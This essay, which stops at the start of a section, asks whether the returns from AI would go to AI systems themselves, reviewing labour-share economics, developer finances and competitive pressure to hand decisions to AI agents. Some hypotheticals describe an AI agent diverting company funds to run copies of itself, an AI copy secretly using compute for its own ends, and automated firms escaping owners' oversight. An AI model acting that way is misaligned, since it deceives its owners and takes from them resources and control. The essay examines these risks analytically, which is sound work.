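# Would the economic returns from AI go to AI systems themselves?

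## What is the claim, and who could receive the returns from AI?

Economics and AI governance both address the question of who would receive the income if artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to do the work that people do now. In most answers, the income goes to people, whether through the companies that build AI, shares in the firms that use it, or lower prices for those firms' customers. Some writers, mostly in AI safety, argue instead that competition will push firms to hand their decisions to AI systems, and that these systems will sooner or later direct the money too, towards ends that no human owner chose. On this view, shareholders lose along with workers, and poor countries lose their main way of catching up with rich ones.

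In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, argues that if machines replace all human labour, the best returns will go to the AI systems instructed to seek them. He concludes that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. Much of the dispute concerns the steps between that premise and that conclusion.

People who would welcome AI-run companies face the same question. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. They write that the returns from automating human labour "will flow *somewhere*", and they see a good chance that, as things stand, the money will go to the few companies that develop the technology. They caution in a footnote that where the gains go is a hard economic question that depends on several markets at once.

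### The candidates

A return is the income from something productive, such as a worker's effort, a machine, a plot of land or an idea. Economists usually divide returns between labour and capital. Labour is human mental and physical effort, and it earns wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) defines capital as everything productive besides labour. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of assets. In the United States, the labour share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If AI does the work, most of that 60 per cent has to go to someone other than workers.

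Developers, the companies that build and sell AI models, could collect the returns by charging for every use. The returns could also go to owners, meaning people with a legal claim on a firm's profits or on a scarce asset such as land or a power station. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises the possibility that gains will go mainly to owners of capital and to a small group of skilled professionals who work well with AI, in which case at least some workers would benefit. Governments could tax whoever collects the returns and pass on the revenue.

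Customers are easy to overlook because they gain through lower prices, which don't appear in anyone's income. They can gain a lot even when other things are going badly. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories Andrew Critch published in 2021, humans lose control of automated companies while those companies sell them an abundance of goods very cheaply.

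AI systems are the odd candidate, since it is not obvious what paying a piece of software would amount to.

### What it would mean for an AI to receive money

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, spend or enter contracts without approval for each step. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, borrow the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. Delegation means giving an agent authority over decisions that people used to make. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that a firm can use a great deal of AI without delegating any decisions to it. For example, an analyst might ask a chatbot for a forecast and then set the price herself.

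Control, the power to decide how a resource is used, usually goes with ownership, the legal claim to the resource and its income. Delegation separates the two, so "the AI receives the return" can mean that the AI decides how the money is used (control), that it holds the money in law (legal title), or that somebody spends the money on the AI's goals (use). For the economics, it is enough that an AI is goal-oriented as Arbel and colleagues define it, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. Goals in this sense need not involve feelings.

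A hypothetical freight company shows how the three can be separate. Two hundred people own its shares, and an AI agent sets its prices, leases its lorries and signs its contracts. Last year customers paid the company $100 million and it spent $80 million. The agent pays no dividend from the remaining $20 million.

Suppose that it puts the whole $20 million into profitable depots and lorries. The AI controls the money, but the shareholders still receive the return, because their shares are worth more and they can sell them. Human managers invest company money this way all the time. Now suppose that $12 million goes into depots and $8 million into computers on which the agent runs copies of itself, working on a problem that has nothing to do with freight. No shareholder asked for this or gains from it. The $8 million has gone to the AI's goals, even though the company owns every machine and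 the agent owns nothing.

In this debate, the second case would usually be called diversion, meaning an AI agent's use of resources for a purpose its owner did not authorise. But money can also be spent on an AI's goals with the owner's permission. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner whose AI-run company is doing well might rationally pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own ends.

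An AI system could also have legal title to assets without benefiting from them. Hadfield and Koh discuss making AI agents legal persons that others can sue, which would require each agent to have assets in its own name for a court to seize. If an agent's only property were a fund locked until someone won damages against it, the agent would own the money but get no use from it.

Most of this would not show up in the accounts. An accountant would probably book the freight company's stray $8 million as investment, and national statistics would count the surplus behind it as income from capital. Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should likely count as consumption. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) So we could not tell from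 a capital share close to 100 per cent who is better off. Shareholders might be very rich, or they might own everything on paper and have no control over it.

Which of those worlds comes about depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which an AI agent pursues what the people it works for want. Hadfield and Koh compare alignment to the problem of incomplete contracts, because a designer cannot specify in advance everything she wants from an agent, much as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) expresses misalignment as D = U − W, where U is the agent's objective and W is the welfare of the person it acts for, both defined over the same outcomes. The subtraction only makes sense if U and W are on a common scale. In the freight company, the $8 million project scores high on U and low on W. If D were zero for every possible decision,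 an agent could control the entire firm and its owners would lose nothing.

### The chain of argument

The claim that AI agents will end up with the returns rests on five steps.

1. AI replaces labour. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, analyses an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income converges to zero. Even there, some inessential work may stay with people. If essential work stays with them as well, the chain breaks here.

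2. Competition forces delegation. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI decide, which is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues rely on. The step fails where checking is cheap, or where the law or the customer insists on a human signature.

3. Agents gain control. An owner who has delegated a decision can normally take it back. The argument needs owners to lose that power, or to lose the ability to tell when they should use it. In Critch's stories the boards of fully mechanised companies can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes present agents as typically dependent on computing power and tools that a human operator provides, and an operator can stop providing them.

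4. Control becomes wealth. A manager with complete control and no purposes apart from its owners' builds up nothing for itself. The agent must have some other use for the money, and must also keep the owners from drawing it out. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who dislikes what the AI is doing with the company might take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up.

5. Owners and poor countries lose. Holding most of today's capital does not guarantee a hold on whatever replaces it, and may even get in the way, according to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Scott Alexander, who described an economy without human managers in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), nonetheless thought that people should remain the "stockholders of last resort". Poor countries lose because their growth has come from giving underused workers better equipment, and that stops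 working once equipment no longer needs workers.

Each of these steps can fail while the others hold. For instance, firms might delegate everything to well-aligned agents, and the firms' owners would then collect all the returns. The half of the last step that concerns poor countries requires only that AI replace labour. Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to slow or end in a world where human owners keep all their property, so a reader could reject the claims that AI agents will gain control and still have reason to worry about growth in countries like Bangladesh.

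An argument with many steps deserves some suspicion, because every step has to hold. Kulveit criticises economists' forecasts that assume people will go on owning the capital, because they rely on many hidden assumptions. He calculates that an analysis with ten assumptions, each 60 per cent likely, holds in 0.6 per cent of worlds. The same arithmetic applies to the argument that AI systems would receive the returns. If its five steps were independent and each 60 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold would be about 8 per cent. Nobody has measured those odds, and the steps are probably not independent. For example, a firm that has delegated everything, and lost the staff who knew how to run it, will find control harder to recover. That dependence would make the overall probability higher than 8 per cent.

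### Two claims that resemble this one

A separate worry is that a few people will own everything. Trammell and Patel argue that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly all wealth will eventually belong to those who are richest when AI replaces labour, or to their heirs. That would be extreme inequality among human beings, with property law working as written. In their future, unlike one where the returns go to AI systems, owners could still take out their money and spend it as they liked. Mowshowitz replies that their forecast assumes, without saying so, that people remain the main holders of capital and keep control of their decisions, which is the point in dispute. Readers confuse the two worries often enough that *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* includes an added note saying that its main concern was humanity's collective position, not inequality between people.

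The other related scenario is a sudden takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, seizes power by force or deception. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture that requires no sharp jump in capabilities and no coordinated grab for power. Managers could make each decision to delegate to AI for sound commercial reasons, and there may be no identifiable day on which control passes.

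The slow version doesn't have to be hostile either. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* describes a "peaceful" disempowerment in which people and AI systems share power and both benefit. It expressly excludes a world where AIs steal humanity's wealth and leave people poor. Under peaceful disempowerment, AI systems might collect a large part of the returns while people lived better than they do today.

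### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How much people would lose is therefore a separate question from whether AI agents would gain. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them looks rich.

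Some made-up growth rates show how the relative kind could pass almost unnoticed. Suppose people direct all spending at the start, and the spending they direct then grows by 5 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 20 per cent. After twenty years, people spend about 2.7 times as much as before, which most households would call a boom. But the economy is about 38 times its old size, so people direct only about 7 per cent of it. Consumer spending now makes up around 70 per cent of American output, so firms have to care what people will buy. If that share were 7 per cent, most firms would have other customers and less reason to care.

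With the same numbers, people could become disempowered in absolute terms even if no one's income fell. AI systems and people would compete for land, energy and raw materials, and the AI systems might be able to pay more. If the price of necessities rose fourfold over those twenty years, a person with 2.7 times the income could buy about a third less of them than before. Kulveit and colleagues add a slower danger, which is that suppliers could stop maintaining the infrastructure for human goods once sales to people make up little of their revenue.

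Hadfield and Koh describe a formal model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than one for one. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until AI production serves only further AI production and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on the assumption that buyers cannot perfectly distinguish the mutants from machines that work as intended.

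## Who is paid when AI does the work and property rights hold?

Suppose that courts still enforce contracts and AI systems do what their owners tell them. Under standard economics, the returns then go to whoever owns something scarce. In a competitive market, an input earns roughly its marginal product, meaning the output that would be lost with one unit less, and the input's owner receives the money. A worker collects her wage because she owns her labour, while a haulage firm that leases a lorry pays the leasing company.

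Usefulness alone does not bring a high return. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a desert in which a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. An owner who digs another well raises his own income and slightly lowers the price for everyone else. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less than they did at the start, because the benefit has gone to the people who drink it. Much of the economics of AI depends on whether machines will also become so plentiful that their owners earn less and the benefit goes to consumers.

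### When machines stop needing workers

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that capital has so far complemented labour more than it has replaced it. A third hammer adds little when people have only two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. The economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 prediction that the accumulation of wealth would keep increasing inequality depends on capital replacing labour easily. The evidence is mostly against him. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is holding production back.

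They expect advanced AI and robotics to change this. Robots that can build and run other robots don't need human workers, so they stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100 per cent. Full automation in their sense requires only that each good or service have a machine-made version that buyers regard as a fairly close substitute. People might still have jobs, even well-paid ones.

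The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use half a per cent more, it is 0.5. Albrecht (2026) notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, that most estimates are well below 1.

A worked example shows why the number 1 matters so much. The constant-elasticity production function, a standard textbook formula, gives output Y from capital K and labour L:

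Y = (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and 0.4 is the weight on capital. We hold labour at 1, so the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6) when the elasticity is 0.5 and to Y = (0.4√K + 0.6)² when it is 2. When capital is 1, output is 1 in both cases and capital owners receive 40 per cent of it. We then raise capital to 100.

| | Capital 1 | Capital 100, elasticity 0.5 | Capital 100, elasticity 2 |
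|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.66 | 21.2 |
| Wages | 0.6 | 1.64 | 2.76 |
| Income of capital owners | 0.4 | 0.011 | 18.4 |
| Capital share | 40% | 0.7% | 87% |

In both cases, owners have a hundred times as many machines as before and the return on each machine falls, but by different amounts. At an elasticity of 0.5, the return on each machine falls 10,000-fold relative to the wage, so the owners' total income shrinks a hundredfold relative to wages. At an elasticity of 2, the return falls only tenfold relative to the wage, so the owners' income grows tenfold relative to wages. If the elasticity were exactly 1, the extra machines and the lower return would cancel out and the capital share would stay at 40 per cent.

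Workers earn more in the column where their share of income falls sharply. This comparison supports only limited conclusions, because the two versions of the formula agree only at the starting point, where they were set to match. But it does show that wages can be more than four times as high as before even when the labour share is 13 per cent.

### Would anyone build that much capital?

No one would make the investment described in the middle column, because savers who wanted a return of 10 per cent a year would stop building machines when capital reached about 2.7, long before it reached 100. Albrecht asks whether anyone would make the investment in the right-hand column either. He finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easy and that the capital share will rise a good deal, but he doubts that the share will reach 100 per cent.

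For that to happen through accumulation, Albrecht argues, the return on one more machine must always stay above a hurdle, however much capital there already is. The hurdle is the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus the value the machine loses over the year. AI hardware loses value fast because next year's model outclasses it. He thinks a loss of 30 per cent a year is plausible, which makes the hurdle 33 per cent. If the return ever drops below that, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital's share of income might settle at 60, 70 or 80 per cent.

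In the formula above, the hurdle determines how far capital grows and how much of income goes to its owners. At an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on a machine starts at 40 per cent and falls towards 16 per cent as capital grows, without ever reaching it. With a hurdle of 33 per cent, capital stops growing at about 2, and its owners receive 48 per cent of income. With a hurdle of 20 per cent, capital grows to 36 and its owners receive 80 per cent. With a hurdle of 13 per cent, capital never stops growing, because the return always stays above the hurdle, and the labour share goes to zero.

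Albrecht's point about obsolescence seems weaker than the rest of the argument. A chip loses value mainly because its successor does the same calculations for less money, so the required return applies to a smaller sum each year. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, an investor who pays $100 for a chip today needs about $33 from it in the first year. Ten years later, equivalent computing costs less than $3 and has to earn less than $1 in its first year. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, leaving only physical wear, which Albrecht puts at about 5 per cent.

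His argument about diminishing returns is stronger. Land, energy or some service that people want only from other people could limit production however cheap chips become. Wages rise if the limit is that service, but if it is land, much of the income goes to landowners. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 per cent today, and they presume it would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the planet.

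### Wages at the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a labour share of zero from a model of how work gets done. The amount of any kind of work done is X = L + Q/α, where L is the human labour used, Q is the computing power ("compute") used, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. He assumes that α is finite for every kind of work, so that enough compute can replicate anything people do, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

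He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else grows. In his model, compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

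At that point an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If the compute that could do an accountant's job rents for $20 an hour, she earns $20 an hour. If her wage were higher, employers would rent the compute instead, and if it were lower, they would compete for her until it reached $20. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because at a higher wage employers would save money by automating their work.

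This result corrects a detail in Albrecht, who writes that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for people. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually become perfect substitutes in all essential work, but people still earn a positive wage because each hour they work frees some compute for another use. The labour share goes to zero only because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo assumes this growth and does not ask whether investors would keep paying for it, so Albrecht's hurdle applies to his model too.

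In Restrepo's analysis, the labour share cannot, in the limit, exceed the human fraction of all computing, counting brains and machines together. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and cites a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ for all the world's computers. With 8 billion people, brains would still account for more than 99.9 per cent of the total. Machine capacity would have to grow by a factor of between 8,000 and 8 million to bring the human fraction down to a half, which would take 13 to 23 years if capacity doubled every year. Restrepo cites an eventual capacity of 10⁵⁴, at which the human fraction would be negligible.

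Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high in his model as they were before AI. To prove this, he imagines sending a small, representative slice of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly what they used to. If the economy already uses its resources efficiently, this move cannot raise total output. Those workers must therefore produce at least as much outside the zone as inside it, and in a competitive market they earn what they produce. Restrepo points out that the proof fails if production also needs a finite input such as land, because employers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He adds that even then, wages and the income from land and other scarce inputs would rise in total, though a worker who owns no land might not benefit.

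The guarantee also covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose. How suddenly they lose depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, machines take over a worker's easiest tasks first, and she has time to move to harder ones. If the limit is software, each breakthrough displaces people at once. Workers whose jobs take longest to automate can earn a large premium, but they lose it as soon as a program can do their last remaining task.

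Most income in this economy goes to the owners of computing resources. In a July 2025 draft, *We Wont be Missed*, Restrepo wrote that it goes to those who "own or control" these resources. These are the same people as long as property rights hold and owners can enforce them.

Few people may own the capital that earns these returns. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Private companies, in which most people cannot invest, now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Houses are the main asset of many families who own no shares, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. This is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital.

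### Why an AI worker earns nothing for itself

The price of compute also sets the price of AI labour. If an AI bookkeeper needs one hour on one chip to do what a person does in an hour, and human bookkeepers charge $30 an hour, the first firm to run the software can charge $29 an hour and keep most of it. But copying software costs almost nothing, so every firm with the right to run the bookkeeper can run many copies. The firms undercut one another until the price reaches the cost of running a copy, say $2 an hour. That $2 goes to the owner of the chip, the power company and the landlord of the data centre, which leaves nothing for the AI bookkeeper.

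A human bookkeeper has more bargaining power because nobody can quickly make a copy of her. She can also leave, so her employer has to match what she could earn elsewhere. If an AI copy demanded $3, its owner would shut it down and start an identical copy at $2. The first copy could not take its skills to another employer, because they are part of software that belongs to its owner.

Being exceptionally good at the job doesn't help an AI get paid either. A brilliant human lawyer can charge a lot because there are few like her and each can work only so many hours. Once the software exists, a brilliant AI lawyer can work in a million offices at once if there are enough chips, so chips are the scarce input. When they are very scarce, other users might bid the rent for a chip up to $25 an hour. The price of AI bookkeeping would then rise to about $25 an hour too, and the extra $23 would go to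 the chip's owner.

Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to business founders. New fortunes now go partly to founders and early employees, which keeps people who are already rich from ending up with everything. They expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". An AI system that started a hugely successful company would be its owner's productive asset, both in law and in the model.

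All this assumes that owners can see what they are buying. Competition between copies removes the AI's pay because an owner can tell a $3 copy from a $2 copy and choose the cheaper one. But suppose a copy billed $2 and secretly used ten cents' worth of computing each hour for its own purposes, and its owner could not detect this. An honest copy would not displace it, because both would bill the same amount, so the wage argument does not rule out this kind of diversion.

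### Do developers keep the returns?

The price of the AI bookkeeper fell to $2 because many firms had the right to run it. If only one developer has a model that good, that developer can charge more and keep the difference. A well-designed model is a scarce asset like any other until a rival can match it.

So far the leading developers have collected a lot of revenue but very little profit. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic for July to September 2026. These can be compared with the figures that NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips in question, published for the three months to 25 October.

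| Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$1.09 |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | −$0.57 billion | −$0.03 |
| NVIDIA | $115.8 billion | +$77.5 billion | +$0.67 |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. OpenAI's loss also matches the "adjusted" margin it gave investors, which leaves out certain costs. Anthropic's adjusted profit was 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

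Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports from the company's share-sale prospectus that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* attributes $72.4 billion of this to an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's own valuation had risen. The operating loss was only $693 million. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is more informative than its net loss. It came to $8.9 billion, or about 55% of revenue. We would expect money to go there if the copying argument is right, although the figure does not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training new models.

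Trammell and Patel mention in a footnote that most of the profit from a new technology has historically gone to the owners of its complements, the things people need in order to use it. Railways, for instance, enriched the people who could now ship their goods cheaply more than they enriched railway engineers or shareholders. Developers still tend to get more than an average firm would. Chips are a complement to AI models, and for now their main designer, NVIDIA, is very profitable. Its quarterly net profit of $65.3 billion was more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

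This pattern may not continue. Part of what chip makers earn comes from investors in AI companies and not yet from people who use AI. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing *The Information*, reports that OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion more in 2027. Either customers will eventually pay enough to cover that spending or the spending will fall. NVIDIA could also lose business to competitors. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, and a margin that high gives other chip designers a reason to compete.

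### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Pessimists about competition expect one seller to dominate AI. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network under the same street doubles the cost without supplying more water. AI looks similar at first because training a leading model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing. Two developers that train equally good models have together paid twice for the same thing.

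Goldstein and Salib, two of the three people who proposed the AI-run company in *How to Count AIs*, argue the other side in *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. There are decent reasons to agree. Running a model costs money every time someone uses it, and when running costs are large compared with training costs, two suppliers are not much more expensive than one. Unlike a pipe network, which lasts for decades, a model loses its lead quickly, so rivals get a new chance with each generation. The market is also big enough for at least two companies to take in $10 billion or more a quarter, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in sales this year. A secure monopolist would also have less reason to release a model like OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which is meant for routine, high-volume work and, according to PYMNTS, costs half as much as two others in its range.

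Open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, also push prices down. Once an open model can do a given job, the price of that job should fall towards the cost of the hardware, because no one can charge for permission to use the model. What a leading developer can earn from a new capability then depends on how far open models and other rivals lag behind. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until someone matches it. The developer takes in $6 billion, twice what it spent on training, if the lag is twelve months, but only $1.5 billion, half of what it spent, if the lag is three months. The length of the lag therefore decides whether developers become one of the main recipients of the returns.

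The same sums can be used to argue that profits will last. If AI systems speed up AI research, the developer with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead might grow. Entering the market is also becoming more expensive. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic IPO Filing* (2026) puts the computing contracts named in Anthropic's prospectus at roughly $637 billion, and few newcomers could commit to anything like that. The article also reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier, and an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026, though the next quarter brought a small loss.

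A developer with a clear lead could also stop selling its best model and use it privately, to design drugs or trade shares. Open models might catch up a year later, but the drugs would already be under patent. The developer's profits would no longer depend on the price of AI, because it would own what the AI had made. This seems the most serious route to lasting profits, since it avoids the price competition that the optimists rely on.

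The kind of growth Anthropic reports comes from a market that is not yet saturated, so it is weak evidence of what margins will be once the market is. On present evidence, large and permanent profits from selling access to models look less likely than not. Temporary profits from frontier models look likely, and they could be very large if the economy is big enough. In either case, the profits belong to the developer's shareholders, and the model is one of the developer's assets.

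### How much reaches customers?

The simplest estimate comes from the bookkeeping example, where customers used to pay $30 an hour and now pay $2, so they keep $28 of every $30, or 93 per cent. If a single developer had no competition and charged $29, customers would keep only $1. Company accounts cannot show where the real economy falls between $1 and $28.

OpenAI's customers paid it $10 billion last quarter, while it spent about $21 billion. Investors are covering the difference for now, though not all of it is a subsidy to customers, because some of the spending went on models they have yet to use. If competition among developers stays as strong as it is today, most of the gain from AI should reach customers in the long run, as most of the gain from railways did.

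Lower prices help people only in proportion to what they buy, and buying requires an income. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, the owners of capital have 87 per cent of the money available to spend, so they would get most of the benefit. A household living on wages alone would still come out well ahead, provided that the things it needed most, such as housing, got cheaper along with services such as bookkeeping.

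Many of the customers are also firms. A company that replaces its $30 bookkeepers with the $2 service at first keeps the $28 as extra profit. Then its competitors buy the same service and cut their prices. The saving passes to these firms' own customers, and the company has to keep using the AI to stay in business.

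## Why would competing firms hand decisions to AI agents?

A firm can buy the $2 bookkeeping service and still have a person decide what to do with the books. AI agents could direct the returns only if firms also let them choose suppliers, set budgets and make investments. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push firms to do this. They give several reasons, though some better explain why a firm would replace its workers than why it would hand over its decisions.

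Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, which could leave firms with strict human oversight unable to compete. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as other work speeds up. Suppose a retailer takes ten days to launch a product, nine for the work and one for a manager to approve it. If AI could give the approval in a tenth of the time, the retailer would save 9 per cent of the ten days. If AI also did the work ten times as fast, the launch would take 1.9 days with the manager and one day without her, so replacing her would save 47 per cent.

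*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect inside the companies that develop AI. It cites a report by Anthropic that sessions of its AI model, Claude, spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. An idle session uses little computing power and one person may be running several, so the waiting is less wasteful than it sounds. But the delay could hurt a company that thinks an early lead will last.

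The other reasons apply to labour in general. AI workers, like the AI bookkeeper, are cheap to copy. Employers of people also have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues see few equivalents for AI. A firm might therefore prefer an AI middle manager even if its decisions were no better than a person's. These reasons don't explain why the firm would hand over its largest decisions, because a big company can easily afford a dozen people to make them.

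Delegation becomes harder to reverse as people invest less in human skill. A company that expects AI to run its purchasing in five years has little reason to train buyers now, and young people have little reason to learn the trade. Five years later, the company may have to use AI because it has no trained buyers.

### From tasks to investment

*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the automated corporation, describes firms gradually delegating decisions to AI over about fifteen years. In the late 2020s, workers consult AI on everyday tasks while companies collect data on what the workers want from each task. Managers rearrange the work into forms that AI handles well, and by the early 2030s they are asking AI what to automate next. People monitor the automated processes closely at first, but AI later takes over most of the monitoring. The first companies with no human workers appear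 in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Over the next few years, many firms stop using human managers, and slow adopters go out of business because they cannot match their rivals' prices. By 2041, AI systems run most new companies and come up with the ideas for them.

The author offers this as one possible path, not a prediction. Nobody in it has to decide that AI should run the economy, since each step is just one more saving. The ending is also milder than the argument about returns requires. Companies with no human control even in theory are still a tiny fraction of the total, and automated firms cause less of the kind of harm people sue over than the human-run firms they replaced.

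*Ascended Economy?* extends delegation to investment. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, its workers and finally its chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises profits. Then a venture capital fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which ends up making batteries for the lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Alexander expected such funds to do well because human fund managers take large fees. In his description, though, people send the fund money and get more back a few years later. The algorithm chooses the investments, but the investors still own what it buys.

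AI developers are the best real example so far of firms delegating to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish between delegating work, delegating the review of that work and delegating decisions. Anthropic has delegated nearly all of the work to Claude, which writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adopts. It has also delegated much of the review. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

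These figures come from voluntary reports, and each company chooses its own measures. AI developers are also probably an extreme case. They mostly produce software, know their own tools better than any customer does, and believe they might never catch up if they fall a few months behind. A hospital or a freight company has less reason to hurry.

### Could firms trade only with one another?

Firms that make decisions in minutes have a reason to deal with each other rather than with firms that take days. Critch builds his stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on this incentive. In them, software that studies a company's cash flow, communications and staff relations begins to recommend more profitable decisions, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they form a small economy among themselves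 in materials, property, construction and utilities. With robots that can build almost anything, this group of firms, which Critch calls the "production web", can eventually operate without buying from anyone outside it.

In one version of Critch's story, companies automate management first, and in another, engineering. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so the firms either switch to digital currencies or use banks that have automated themselves. All the versions end the same way because competition keeps removing slower ways of producing, whichever job is automated first. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company would not stop the process.

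Whether the web could last without human customers is partly a physical question. Alexander imagines one company that turns mining robots into steel and another that turns steel into mining robots. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation of robots can then be 20 per cent larger than the last, whether or not people buy any steel. If a robot produces only 9 tonnes, the two companies shrink unless someone outside supplies them. A real loop would also need energy, land and thousands of other inputs, but the arithmetic works without a consumer. An early commenter on the essay objected that robots could replace managers and investors but not consumers. This objection applies more to how such an economy would start than to whether it could keep going.

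Alexander had the same doubt about the start. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next exist to sell to those companies, and so on, so nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He thought it could still happen by accident if a hundred layers of firms separated a mine from the final customer and each layer wanted something slightly different from the one before. If each layer kept 99 per cent of the previous layer's purpose, 37 per cent would be left after a hundred layers; at 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would be left. This calculation assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. In an ordinary market, customers correct some of them, because a firm loses sales if it makes things the next layer doesn't want.

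As with the freight company, what happens to the surplus matters more than who the customers are. Each robot in the steel example leaves a surplus of 2 tonnes, and the owners might reinvest it for thirty years because they can't easily find a return better than 20 per cent. An outsider would see the same growth in robots and steel if an AI agent were reinvesting everything for its own purposes. Trade between automated firms is therefore weak evidence that people have lost the returns. Competition forces a firm to produce cheaply, but it doesn't determine who spends the surplus.

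### How quickly would delegation spread?

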